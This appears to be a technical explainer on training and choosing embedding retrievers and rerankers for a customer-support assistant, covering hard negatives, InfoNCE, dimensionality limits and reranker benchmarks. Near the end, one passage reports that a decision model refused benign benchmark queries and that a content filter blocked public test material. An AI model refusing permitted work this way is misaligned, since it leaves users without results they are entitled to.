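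Giga-Embeddings and Qwen3 both start from decoders, in which a token's vector can draw only on earlier text. Giga-Embeddings removes this restriction, while Qwen3 keeps it. The largest Giga model has 10 billion weights but uses only about 1.8 billion for any one token, so it is faster than the family's ordinary 3-billion-weight model.

**Pooling.** The model has to reduce its token vectors to one vector for the whole text. Giga-Embeddings averages them, while Qwen3 Embedding adds an end marker to the text and uses the marker's vector. Published scores don't show which method is better. On MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores higher than the largest Giga model in English (75.2 to 72.2) and lower in Russian (71.4 to 75.0), but the two also differ in training data. Moreira and colleagues saw a substantial improvement when they let each token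 in their own models draw on the text both before and after it.

The input format also matters. The Qwen3 models take a short task instruction before each question, and passages go in unchanged, so one index can serve several tasks. *GigaEmbeddings* (Kolodin, Khomich and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the Giga recipe, reports a score of 69.3 on a Russian benchmark with written instructions and 68.5 with short fixed prefixes. A company that uses a published model should copy its input format exactly.

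**Broad contrastive pretraining.** In contrastive training, the model learns to give matching texts similar embeddings and other texts dissimilar ones. The first stage uses a very large number of loosely matched pairs, such as a title and the article beneath it. For Qwen3 Embedding, a 32-billion-weight language model generated about 150 million pairs. It generated the search pairs from real documents, using a prompt that specified who might be searching, in which language, and how long and difficult the question should be. The 2025 Giga model scored 68.7 without this stage and 69.3 with it. A company that fine-tunes a published model gets the benefit of this stage without having to run it.

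**Fine-tuning with hard negatives.** A hard negative is a wrong passage similar enough to the right one to be useful for training. Each Giga-Embeddings training example has one right passage and seven hard negatives, and each update uses 1,024 examples, or 8,192 passages. The Qwen3 team fine-tuned on high-quality labelled data plus 12 million of its synthetic pairs, selected for a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two texts. It then merged the weights of several saved versions of the model, which tends to make a model more robust.

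**Multitask tuning.** The last stage of Giga-Embeddings training adds classification and clustering tasks. The developers convert a classification dataset to the search format by treating another text from the same class as the right answer and texts from other classes as wrong ones. A company that needs only search has little reason to copy this stage.

The smallest Giga model, with 480 million weights, also learned to reproduce the similarities that a larger embedding model computed. That raised its scores by 0.09 to 0.22 points. Kolodin and colleagues evaluated each model once, so gains this small could be noise.

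### The InfoNCE loss and its temperature

Both families train with a loss called InfoNCE. For a question whose right passage has similarity *s*⁺ and whose wrong passages have similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over the candidates, and the loss is the cross-entropy of picking the right one. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The table shows each candidate's probability at two temperatures.

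| Candidate | Similarity | Probability at τ = 0.05 | Probability at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Wrong passage A | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Wrong passage B | 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.20 |
| Wrong passage C | 0.10 | 0.0000007 | 0.17 |
| Loss | | 0.13 | 1.10 |

The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong passage's similarity is that passage's probability divided by the temperature τ, so wrong passages with higher probabilities have more influence on the update. At a temperature of 0.05, passage A accounts for more than 99.9% of the push away from wrong passages. At a temperature of 1, it accounts for only 45%, and the rest comes from passages that the model already ranks far below the right one.

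A temperature of 1 also limits how far the loss can fall. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the loss with three wrong passages cannot fall below 0.34, even if the model separates the right passage from the wrong ones perfectly. Current recipes use much lower temperatures, such as 0.02 for Giga-Embeddings. At that temperature, passage A would get a probability of only 0.007, and training would concentrate on wrong passages whose similarity to the query is within a few hundredths of the right one's. Low temperatures also make labelling errors more harmful, since a right passage mislabelled as wrong is usually among the closest to the query.

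### Choosing the wrong passages

The wrong passages that take the least compute are in-batch negatives, which are the right passages for the other questions in the same update. Giga-Embeddings pretraining uses batches of 16,384 pairs, so each question gets 16,383 wrong passages without any extra encoding. Most of them are easy because their embeddings are already far from the question's, as with a refund question and a passage about exporting invoices.

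In-batch negatives cause errors when many examples share an answer. In a batch of 512 customer messages spread evenly over 77 intents, each message has about seven others with the same intent, and the loss would push it away from all of them. For this reason, Kolodin and colleagues left in-batch negatives out of multitask tuning in 2025. The 2026 recipe also leaves them out of fine-tuning.

Developers mine for harder negative examples by running an existing retriever over the collection and keeping high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled as right. For the annual-plan refund question, mining would turn up the passage on monthly plans, which the model needs to learn to distinguish from the correct one.

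It would also turn up false negatives, passages that answer the question but aren't labeled as answers. Public training sets contain many of them. In MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, annotators looked at a few passages that one search system returned for each question and marked the ones that answered it. Developers then treat every other passage as wrong.

Suppose two of the company's passages state its 30-day refund rule, but only one is labelled as correct. The labelled passage has a similarity of 0.80, and the unlabelled one has a similarity of 0.85. If the unlabelled passage is added to the earlier example at a temperature of 0.05, it gets a probability of 0.71, and the labelled passage's probability drops to 0.26. About 95% of the push against passages treated as wrong then falls on a correct answer.

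A common remedy is to drop any mined candidate that scores too close to the right passage. Moreira and colleagues set the limit at 95% of the right passage's similarity, here 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The filter removes the unlabelled refund passage at 0.85 and keeps passage A at 0.70. But it would also remove the monthly-plan passage if that scored 0.78, even though the passage is wrong and highly informative as a negative. A correct passage in unusual wording that scored 0.72 would stay in as a negative. The Qwen3 recipe drops a candidate only if it scores more than 0.1 above the right passage. The limit here would be 0.90, so the refund passage at 0.85 would also stay in as a negative.

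### Relabelling with a language model

A language model can check whether a passage answers the question, which a similarity-based filter does not do. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review the hard negatives of about 680,000 training questions from seven public datasets, then had the more expensive GPT-4o recheck the questions that GPT-4o-mini flagged. They left one dataset, on counter-arguments, unchanged because its task is not ordinary search. The resulting collection is called RLHN, short for "relabelling hard negatives".

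GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 67% of the questions in MS MARCO, 33% in Natural Questions and 3% in a dataset of scientific papers. The team then trained the same small encoder, E5-base, on several versions of the data and tested it on 16 search datasets from the BEIR benchmark, seven of which had no counterpart in the training data. The scores are nDCG@10.

| What happens to flagged passages | All 16 datasets | The 7 unseen datasets |
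|---|---|---|
| They stay in as wrong passages | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| The whole training question goes | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Only the flagged passages go | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| They become right passages | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling also raised a 7-billion-weight model from 0.504 to 0.518, while removing the flagged passages made it slightly worse. On a second benchmark covering areas such as law and finance, relabelling raised E5-base from 0.368 to 0.386. The gains are modest and uneven, and on Climate-FEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change, relabelling lowered the score from 0.391 to 0.367.

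The labels are far from perfect. On 670 question–passage pairs, Cohen's kappa with human assessors was only 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. For a question that asked which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine. In another case, GPT-4o's label exposed an error in the original labels, which had accepted a passage that gave the wrong founding year for the National Hockey League.

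*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different procedure with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model copies out any part of each passage that answers the question, then ranks these extracts. If a hard negative's extract ranks above the labelled positive's, the procedure relabels that hard negative as a positive. If it ranks lower, the procedure drops the hard negative from the training set because its status is uncertain. Only passages with no answer remain as negatives.

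E5-base scored 0.521 on BEIR when trained on this data, compared with 0.511 for the 95% filter and 0.515 for RLHN. The procedure failed with a weaker labeller, Qwen3-8B, which relabelled 31% of negatives as correct passages, about twice as many as the larger model did. The retriever's score fell to 0.501, below the 0.508 it reached with no relabelling. A company should therefore have people check a sample of relabelled passages before training on them.

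The scores that Choi and colleagues give for relabelling without removal are unreliable. All 16 match, to three decimals, scores that Thakur and colleagues had already published for a different treatment, removing the passages that GPT-4o-mini flagged. This looks like a copying error, so the claim that relabelling and removal work much better together than apart needs another test.

More training data can make an embedding model worse. Thakur and colleagues cut their collection from 1.6 million training pairs to 680,000 by dropping eight of its 15 datasets, and the average score on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 0.519 to 0.529. They used BEIR results to choose what to drop, so the benefit may be smaller on other data.

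### Why machine-written negatives can fail

If mined negatives are sometimes correct answers and often uninformative, a language model could write better ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* on four question-answering and search datasets, one Chinese and three English. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model on about 10,000 questions per dataset and changed only the negatives, except that their own method also changed the loss. The table gives averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

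| Negatives for each question | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random passages | 62.81 | 72.72 |
| 15 mined by keyword search | 64.65 | 71.70 |
| Machine-written only, simple prompt | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| 15 mined and 3 machine-written, simple prompt | 63.05 | 70.25 |
| 15 mined and 3 machine-written, the paper's method | 66.55 | 74.09 |

When all the negatives in training were machine-written, the model lost its ability to search. Such negatives have a recognisable style, so the model can reject them by style rather than by whether they answer the question. This doesn't work in a real collection, where people wrote every passage.

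Including three machine-written passages among 15 mined ones was enough to worsen results on three of the four datasets. The model soon learned to recognise the machine-written passages, and their share of the loss fell to nearly zero. But their gradients stayed large and drifted away from the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages.

In the paper's own method, a language model first lists the requirements that the right passage meets, such as the correct company and the correct year. It then writes a passage that breaks one of them, using real passages as a guide to style. During training, an extra term in the loss spreads these machine-written negatives over a range of similarity scores, so that the embedding model cannot recognise them by their score. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, training with mined negatives alone gave a result of 56.75, and the full method gave 59.02.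 Removing the extra term reduced the full method's result to 57.61, and keeping the term but using ordinary machine-written passages reduced it to 57.11.

Random negatives gave better recall@10 than mined ones, and recall matters most for a first-stage retriever. These results suggest that a company should try random negatives before a more elaborate method. The results are not evidence against machine-written questions, which the Qwen3 recipe pairs with real documents.

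### How much a single vector can represent

Better training data cannot remove every limit on embeddings. A vector has a fixed number of dimensions (the numbers it contains), which limits which sets of passages can rank highest for any question. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for a collection of *n* passages in which, for every possible set of *k* passages, some question should return exactly that set. The bound assumes that every passage in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it, where the margin γ leaves room for noise and rounding.

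Take two different sets, with passage *i* only in the first and passage *j* only in the second. One question must score *i* above *j* by 2γ, and the other must score *j* above *i* by 2γ. Since all vectors have length 1, this is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so the number of sets is limited:

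$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

With a margin of 0.1, the right-hand side is 11 to the power *d*. A million passages form about 500 billion pairs, which require at least 12 dimensions. Sets of 100 passages require at least 425 dimensions, and sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 dimensions.

The team also built a test, LIMIT, from very simple sentences. Each of its 50,000 documents lists what one person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing and has two correct answers. These answers cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the documents. Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall@100. Even when the collection contained only those 46 documents, no model ranked every correct answer in its top 20.

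Fine-tuning on similar questions raised one model's recall@10 only to 2.8%, so unfamiliar subject matter was not the main cause of the failure. The bound does not explain it either. For pairs among 46 documents, the bound requires only three dimensions at a margin of 0.1, and 12 dimensions were enough when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, without text or a language model. Models with thousands of dimensions still failed, probably because of how they turn text into vectors.

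Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) responded with a more optimistic theorem in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They first found the largest margin possible with unlimited dimensions. If every set of *k* passages must be retrievable, it is about 1/(2√*k*), which is 0.35 for pairs and 0.05 for sets of 100. The earlier figure of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 assumed a margin of 0.1, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

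They then proved that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* ln *n* is enough to get close to the best margin. Going from a million passages to a billion multiplies that number by only 1.5. A matching lower bound shows that for the best margin, up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as *k* ln(*n*/*k*).

The two papers also reach different conclusions from experiments with freely adjusted vectors. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE and, extrapolating from small cases, estimated that 4,096 dimensions could represent all pairs among at most 250 million passages. Bangachev and colleagues used a sigmoid loss, which treats each question–passage pair as a separate yes/no decision. They could represent all pairs of passages in close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum, almost regardless of the collection's size. The earlier limit therefore came largely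 from the loss. However, the sigmoid result counts any positive margin as a success, and rounding would erase a very small one.

A company can't use either theorem to decide how many dimensions its embeddings need. The constant in the more favorable theorem grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the fraction of the best margin given up. For a 10% loss that factor is 10,000, so the proof does not guarantee that 1,000 dimensions are enough for any particular collection. Both theorems concern only whether suitable vectors exist, while a real model must also compute them from text and handle questions that weren't in its training data. The theorems also require every specified set to be retrieved without error, whereas the support assistant only needs the right passage to be among 50 results. Finding out which real questions will fail requires testing.

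### Multi-vector and keyword search

Late interaction, or multi-vector search, keeps a vector for every token instead of pooling them into one. For each token of the question, the system finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up these best matches:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

If a question is reduced to two tokens, "annual" and "refund", their best matches in the right passage might score 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.7. The monthly-plan passage might match "refund" at 0.9 but "annual" at only 0.5, for a total of 1.4. This method preserves the distinction between the passages because it doesn't average the token vectors, and the company can still compute the passage vectors in advance.

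The main drawback of multi-vector models is the storage they need. Moreira and colleagues describe several models that search images of document pages, the smallest of which can cut a page into eight tiles of 256 tokens each, with a vector of 3,072 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, such a page takes 12.6 megabytes, compared with 6 kilobytes for a single vector, so the team also tested shorter vectors. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model did much better than the single-vector ones but was still far from solving the test.

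Keyword search nearly solved the task. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the passage's length. In effect, it has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%.

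Keyword search and embedding search fail on different questions, so many systems run both and merge the results, which is called hybrid search. The two produce scores on different scales, so a common way to merge them uses only the ranks, adding up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. A passage in 10th place on both lists gets 2/70, or 0.029. One that is 1st by keywords and 40th by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. Hybrid search suits a support assistant because customers paste exact error codes and also describe problems in words that the help pages never use.

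### Testing the retriever on the company's own questions

The most useful metric is recall@k, with *k* set to the number of passages that go to the reranker, here 50. A few hundred real questions are enough for a workable test. Labellers should judge passages from keyword search and from every embedding model being compared. If they judge only what the current retriever returns, a new model gets no credit for finding relevant passages that the current one missed.

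High average recall can hide poor results on one type of question. If recall is 97% on 270 ordinary questions and 47% on 30 questions that contain an error code, overall recall is still 92%. Recall is therefore worth computing separately for exact names and codes, for questions that combine two conditions or contain a negation, and for questions in customers' own words where the documents use technical terms. The remedy for missed error codes is keyword search, and the remedy for missed synonyms is more training pairs in customers' language.

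As with any component, some questions should be kept out of tuning. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this safeguard in a test of AI agents that prepare training data for a small embedding model. The agents mine negatives, mix datasets and retrain the model up to 20 times. They see its scores on five search datasets, while five others stay hidden until the end.

Changing the embedding model requires re-encoding the whole collection, because vectors from two models are not comparable, even when both have 1,024 numbers. Fine-tuning an existing model shifts its vectors too. Kolodin and colleagues measured their largest model at 114,500 tokens per second on 1,024-token inputs. At that speed, 5,000 passages of 300 tokens take 13 seconds and ten million take about seven hours. The company can build the new index beside the old one, run the test questions against both, and then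 switch the question encoder and the index together. It also needs to recalibrate any similarity cut-off.

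## Training and choosing a reranker

After the retriever returns its 50 candidates for the refund question, a reranker can put them in a better order. The company has to choose a model and decide how many candidates are worth scoring.

### Scoring the question and passage together

A cross-encoder takes the question and one passage as a single text, with a marker between them. In an encoder, each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens on both sides of the marker. An output layer then turns one final vector *h* into a score:

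$$s(q,d) = w \cdot h(q,d) + b$$

The reranker compares the words of the query and the passage before compressing them into a vector, so it can keep details that a stored passage vector would lose.

Bhuyan and Deka (2026), in *KhyontekAl at CheckThat! 2026*, measured how much reranking helps find the scientific paper that a social media post refers to without linking to it. They used MRR@5, which averages 1/rank of the right paper and counts 0 if the paper is not in the top five. A fine-tuned embedding model alone scored 0.584. Reranking with a ready-made cross-encoder raised this to 0.595, and reranking with one fine-tuned on the task's examples raised it to 0.622, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the cross-encoder.

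A cross-encoder is too slow to search a whole collection because it must run once per passage for every question, while a bi-encoder with a finished index runs only once per question. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, ran a nine-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card at about 11 short passages per second. At that speed, scoring 100 candidates takes about nine seconds and scoring a million passages takes about 25 hours.

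A reranker can do some of its work before a question arrives. In *DoPR* (Dai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model processes each document and stores internal states for a small number of the document's most important tokens. When a question arrives, the reranker processes only the question and combines it with the stored states. This cut the delay by a factor of up to eight. It kept 97.1% of the full reranker's average nDCG@10 with a 0.6-billion-weight model and 99.5% with an 8-billion-weight model. However, the stored tokens are the same for every question, and on one set of debate topics the smaller model kept only 91.9%.

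### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

A pointwise loss treats each passage as a separate yes/no question and applies the cross-entropy loss to σ(*s*), the score after the logistic function. A pairwise loss compares a right passage with a wrong one. The usual version, RankNet, is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}\right)$$

A listwise loss compares all the passages at once. ListNet turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and compares them with target shares *t*:

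$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_i t_i \ln \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In the simplest version, the target is 1 for the right passage and 0 for the others, which gives the loss the same form as InfoNCE. The table shows three models' scores for the right passage, which is about annual refunds, and for two wrong passages. The pointwise loss averages over the passages, and the pairwise loss averages over the two right–wrong pairs.

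| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual refunds (right) | 4.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Monthly refunds (wrong) | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Exporting invoices (wrong) | −2.0 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Pointwise loss | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Listwise loss | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

Model 3 puts the wrong refund passage first, yet its pointwise loss is lower than Model 1's. Model 1 has the right order but gives the monthly passage a score of 3, which the logistic function turns into a 95% chance of relevance. Model 2's scores are each 3.5 lower than Model 1's, so the two models have the same pairwise and listwise losses, which depend only on differences between scores.

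Pointwise training therefore suits a system that must also detect when no candidate is good enough. A reranker trained with either of the other losses can order passages well while its scores shift up or down from one question to the next.

The pairwise and listwise losses differ most when several wrong passages outscore the right one. Suppose the right passage scores 0 and two wrong ones score 5 and 2. The pairwise loss pushes both wrong scores down hard, with slopes of 0.99 and 0.88. The listwise loss has slopes of 0.95 and 0.05, so nearly all of the correction goes to the top-scoring passage.

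### Negatives and teachers

In use, a reranker scores only passages that the retriever has ranked highly, so its training negatives should also come from the retriever's top results. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) pairs each right document with seven wrong ones, drawn at random from the top 100 results of a BM25 keyword search. As with embedding models, some of these hard negatives will be unlabelled right answers. If the company later replaces its retriever, the new one will make different mistakes from those the reranker trained on, which is a reason to mine new negatives and retrain.

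A company without labels can have a language model produce them. Elastic, which sells search software, describes running a search engine on many queries, asking a language model to judge the results, and training a reranker on the judgements.

Distillation trains a small reranker on a large one's scores. If Model 1 in the table were the teacher, the softmax would turn its scores into target shares of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, which would replace the 1, 0 and 0 in the listwise loss. The student then learns that the monthly passage is a near miss and the invoice passage is irrelevant, a distinction that the original labels don't make. A correct passage that nobody labelled can also get a high target. The teacher's mistakes become targets too, so a sample of its rankings needs checking. A teacher can also supply a ranking without scores. RankVicuna and RankZephyr, two rerankers with seven billion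 weights each, learned from rankings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What larger rerankers gain

Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, tested whether small training runs can predict the quality of large models. They trained encoders of six sizes, from 17 million to one billion weights, with each of the three losses. Every model saw 100,000 web-search queries from MS MARCO once and then reranked the top 100 BM25 results. The team fitted this curve to the models with up to 150 million weights:

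$$M(N,D) = a - bN^{-\gamma} - dD^{-\delta}$$

*M* is nDCG@10, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training steps and *a* is the curve's upper limit. The table compares the curve's forecasts with the scores of the two largest models.

| Loss | 400M forecast | 400M actual | 1B forecast | 1B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.379 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
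| Listwise | 0.370 | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.373 |

The curve above predicted scores that were too high in five of the six cases. A simpler curve based on size alone predicted scores that were too low, so the paper's description of its forecasts as typically conservative fits only the simpler curve. That curve missed by 0.009 to 0.024 on average, while going from 400 million to one billion weights raised scores by only 0.005 to 0.009. Forecasts like these show roughly where quality levels off, but they are too coarse to show whether the last increase in size is worthwhile.

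The pairwise loss gave the best rankings at both sizes. But it gave the least regular results on a second measure, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

The compute advice follows from the same curve. If the budget is *N* × *D*, the best model size for the pairwise loss grows as the budget to the power 0.26. Ten times the compute should then go into a model 1.8 times as large and 5.5 times as much training. For the pointwise loss the factors are 1.3 and 7.6. (The paper also says that pointwise training needs larger models and not more data, which contradicts its own formula.)

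A direct test only partly supported the advice. At equal compute, a 68-million-parameter model had a higher nDCG@10 than a 400-million-parameter one with the pointwise and pairwise losses, but a lower one with the listwise loss. All of this evidence comes from one model family and one type of search.

Larger rerankers help more on hard questions. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3 rerankers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights on the same data. On ten ordinary search datasets, the average nDCG@10 rose only from 0.547 to 0.551 and 0.554. On BRIGHT, a benchmark that requires reasoning to match questions with the right documents, it rose from 0.285 to 0.340 and 0.346. Larger rerankers are also slower. In *RenderRank* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 reranker ran at about a third of the speed of the 0.6-billion-weight one.

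### Decision models as rerankers

A decision model can also work as a reranker without further training. Gruber compared 22 such set-ups, built on 19 decision models from 12 vendors, with nine dedicated rerankers, which are trained for relevance. Every system reranked the same candidates on 35 test sets, with 3,315 distinct queries in total.

Gruber prompted the decision models in two ways. In the per-passage form, Gruber sent one request per candidate, asking whether the passage was relevant, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the multiple-choice form, Gruber listed up to 100 candidates in one request, asking which was the most relevant, and used each option's probability as that passage's score. Gruber ran three models in both forms.

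The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the systems. The overall figure is an average over six groups of test sets, and the cost at list prices is an average over all 35 sets.

| System | Type | Overall | BEIR | BRIGHT | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage Rerank 3 | Dedicated | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.233 | $2.84 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | Dedicated | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.235 | $5.05 |
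| Perplexity Decider v1.2, per passage | Decision | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.253 | $1.27 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3, multiple choice | Decision | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.263 | $0.99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Rerank 8B | Dedicated | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.205 | $2.80 |
| Jev 1.14, per passage | Decision | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.250 | $3.36 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Dedicated | 0.471 | 0.493 | 0.127 | $0.60 |
| First stage only | | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.137 | |

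The best decision models tied with the best commercial rerankers at 20% to 45% of their cost. Dedicated rerankers scored about 0.02 higher on the ordinary searches in BEIR, but on BRIGHT, 17 of the 22 decision set-ups beat the best dedicated reranker. Small rerankers did badly on BRIGHT, and bge-reranker-v2-m3 ranked the results slightly worse than the keyword search had.

The tie may not hold against Cohere's newer reranker, which was released in October and which Gruber did not test. The per-passage question also included a definition of relevance, which the dedicated rerankers did not receive. Training for relevance still helps small models. Gruber cites a comparison of rerankers and decision models built on the same base models. The dedicated rerankers were 0.05 to 0.29 better at sizes up to nine billion weights and level at 27 billion.

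The tests closest to the support assistant used 20 chunks of 2,000 tokens from an embedding search. Nine systems, five of them decision set-ups, scored within 0.01 of each other and cost $0.59 to $2.82 per 1,000 queries. Each chunk had the label of its whole document, so these results do not show which system is best at finding the chunk that contains the answer.

In the multiple-choice form, some models rely on the order in which the retriever listed the candidates. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, shuffling the list lowered Perplexity v1.2's score from 0.787 to 0.657, below the keyword search's 0.679. Version 1.3 fell from 0.802 to 0.753, and Nace's Drex Max v1.1 fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. Over all the test sets, shuffling lowered Perplexity v1.3's score by only 0.018. Relying on the order does little harm when the candidates come from a good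 retriever, because its order is mostly right. If a system pools candidates from several searches without a merged ranking, the per-passage form is safer.

Drex Max's results also show that a general leaderboard is a poor guide to reranking performance. The model led an index of decision models on 13 November, but among the 14 indexed models that Gruber tested as rerankers, it came last with multiple choice and third with per-passage questions.

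**Long documents.** One group of tests used German documents with a median length of 8,390 tokens and questions whose answers could be anywhere in the text. When Gruber cut the documents to their first 1,024 tokens, all 31 systems worsened the results of a good embedding search. With the first 8,192 tokens, 23 of them significantly improved the results. Voyage Rerank 2.5, for example, scored 0.454 with 1,024 tokens and 0.664 with 8,192, compared with 0.550 for the search alone.

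Some commercial rerankers truncate long documents without warning. When Gruber placed the sentence that answered a query near the start of a long document, Cohere Rerank 3.5 scored the document 0.85. When the sentence was more than 5,000 tokens in, the score was 0.02, the same as without the sentence. Anyone can run this test on a reranker before buying it.

**Refusals and filters.** GPT-6 Luna refused 142 of 6,003 queries (2.4%), including 18% of those in one set of mathematics and science questions. Google's content filter blocked 409 queries to Gemini Decision 1 (6.8%), with a high of 39% on one German set, although all the material came from well-known public benchmarks. Both models used the multiple-choice form, where a single objectionable passage can block the whole query. One German forum page appeared in 61 of the blocked queries.

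Gruber scored every lost query as 0, which left Gemini at 0.497 overall. Resending the blocked queries with one request per passage would raise this to 0.530. An assistant that uses such a model needs this fallback, or at least one that keeps the retriever's order.

### How many candidates to rerank

Reranking more candidates makes it more likely that the right passage is among them, but it also adds wrong passages that the reranker may score too high. Suppose a reranker scores one irrelevant passage in 1,000 above the right one. This will rarely happen with 50 candidates, but with 20,000, about 20 wrong passages would score above the right one and push it out of the top ten.

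Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, combined strong embedding searches with the best rerankers of the time and kept increasing the number of candidates. Results improved at first, then gradually declined, and with enough candidates they could be worse than without reranking.

Later tests mostly rerank five to 100 candidates, a range in which depth usually has little effect. Bhuyan and Deka got MRR@5 between 0.593 and 0.595 at every depth from 20 to 100. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, reranked 50 and 100 SciFact candidates with two decision models. With 50 candidates, Jev raised nDCG@10 to 0.780, from 0.641 for the embedding search. Going to 100 roughly doubled the cost and changed the results too little to distinguish from chance.

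How much depth helps also depends on the reranker. In *RidgeRank* (2026), which tested on images of document pages, the retriever alone had an nDCG@5 of 0.609. A 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 reranker scored between 0.603 and 0.626 at every depth. The better of the paper's own two rerankers scored 0.652 with five candidates, 0.711 with 20 and 0.705 with 100. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a cleaned-up version of BRIGHT, the small MiniLM reranker barely improved results with ten candidates and made them worse with 100.

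Input length is also a problem for models that process all the candidates together, because each candidate adds to it. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that the quality of an agent's answers stopped improving, or fell, beyond 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another.

A company can narrow down how many candidates to rerank before it runs any reranker. If the right passage is among the first 20 results for 90% of test questions, the first 50 for 96% and the first 100 for 97%, then going from 50 to 100 doubles the work and can help at most one question in 100. Elastic plots the same kind of limit using an "oracle", a perfect reranker that sorts the candidates by their true labels. On two of the BRIGHT sets in Gruber's tests, the top 100 contained a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of queries, so only a better retriever could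 help much. For short passages and a good retriever, 20 to 50 candidates is a reasonable starting point.

The comparison should include a baseline without reranking. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) reranked 30 candidates and kept ten. This made answers more faithful to the sources on one mixed collection but hurt results on another, WYDOT, where the right answer depended on a document's year and version. The embedding search had already ranked the WYDOT passages correctly, but the cross-encoder moved up passages on the same topic from the wrong year. For the support assistant, ordinary code could remove passages about plans the customer does not have before the reranker runs.

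*Every Clause Counts* (2026) found a similar weakness when queries specify the audience, format or length of the document they want. On a measure of how well rankings respond to such conditions, the best open reranker scored 14.5 and GPT-4o scored 33.5. The paper's own method, which uses separate small questions about each document and multiplies the answers, scored 50.9.

### Rerankers that write text

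A generative reranker outputs its judgments as text. RankGPT, an early example, prompts a language model to write out a group of candidates in order of relevance, then moves to the next group in the list. Rank1 and similar models write out their reasoning before judging a passage.

Reranking with a large language model can be very expensive. Gruber cites $0.596 per query for RankGPT with GPT-4, about 470 times the cost of Perplexity v1.2. GPT-4 is an old and expensive model, so the gap is smaller with current ones. MongoDB (2025) reports that its reranker was up to 60 times cheaper, up to 48 times faster and up to 15% more accurate than leading language models. Those are best-case figures from a company that sells the reranker.

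Independent results also give little reason to use written rankings for ordinary searches. On the ten datasets that Dai and colleagues used, RankGPT with GPT-4o averaged 0.531, while their trained reranker with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.547.

If a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning about each of 100 candidates, it generates 20,000 tokens per query. At an assumed price of $1 per million output tokens, that costs $20 per 1,000 queries, not counting the input. Running the candidates in parallel reduces the delay, but the system still has to wait for the model to finish writing.

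The case for reasoning is strongest on hard questions. In Li and Wagle's tests on general decision questions, reasoning made a small model much more accurate. Reranking may not benefit as much. Gruber's tests did not include a reranker that reasons in writing, and the decision models that did best on BRIGHT wrote no text.

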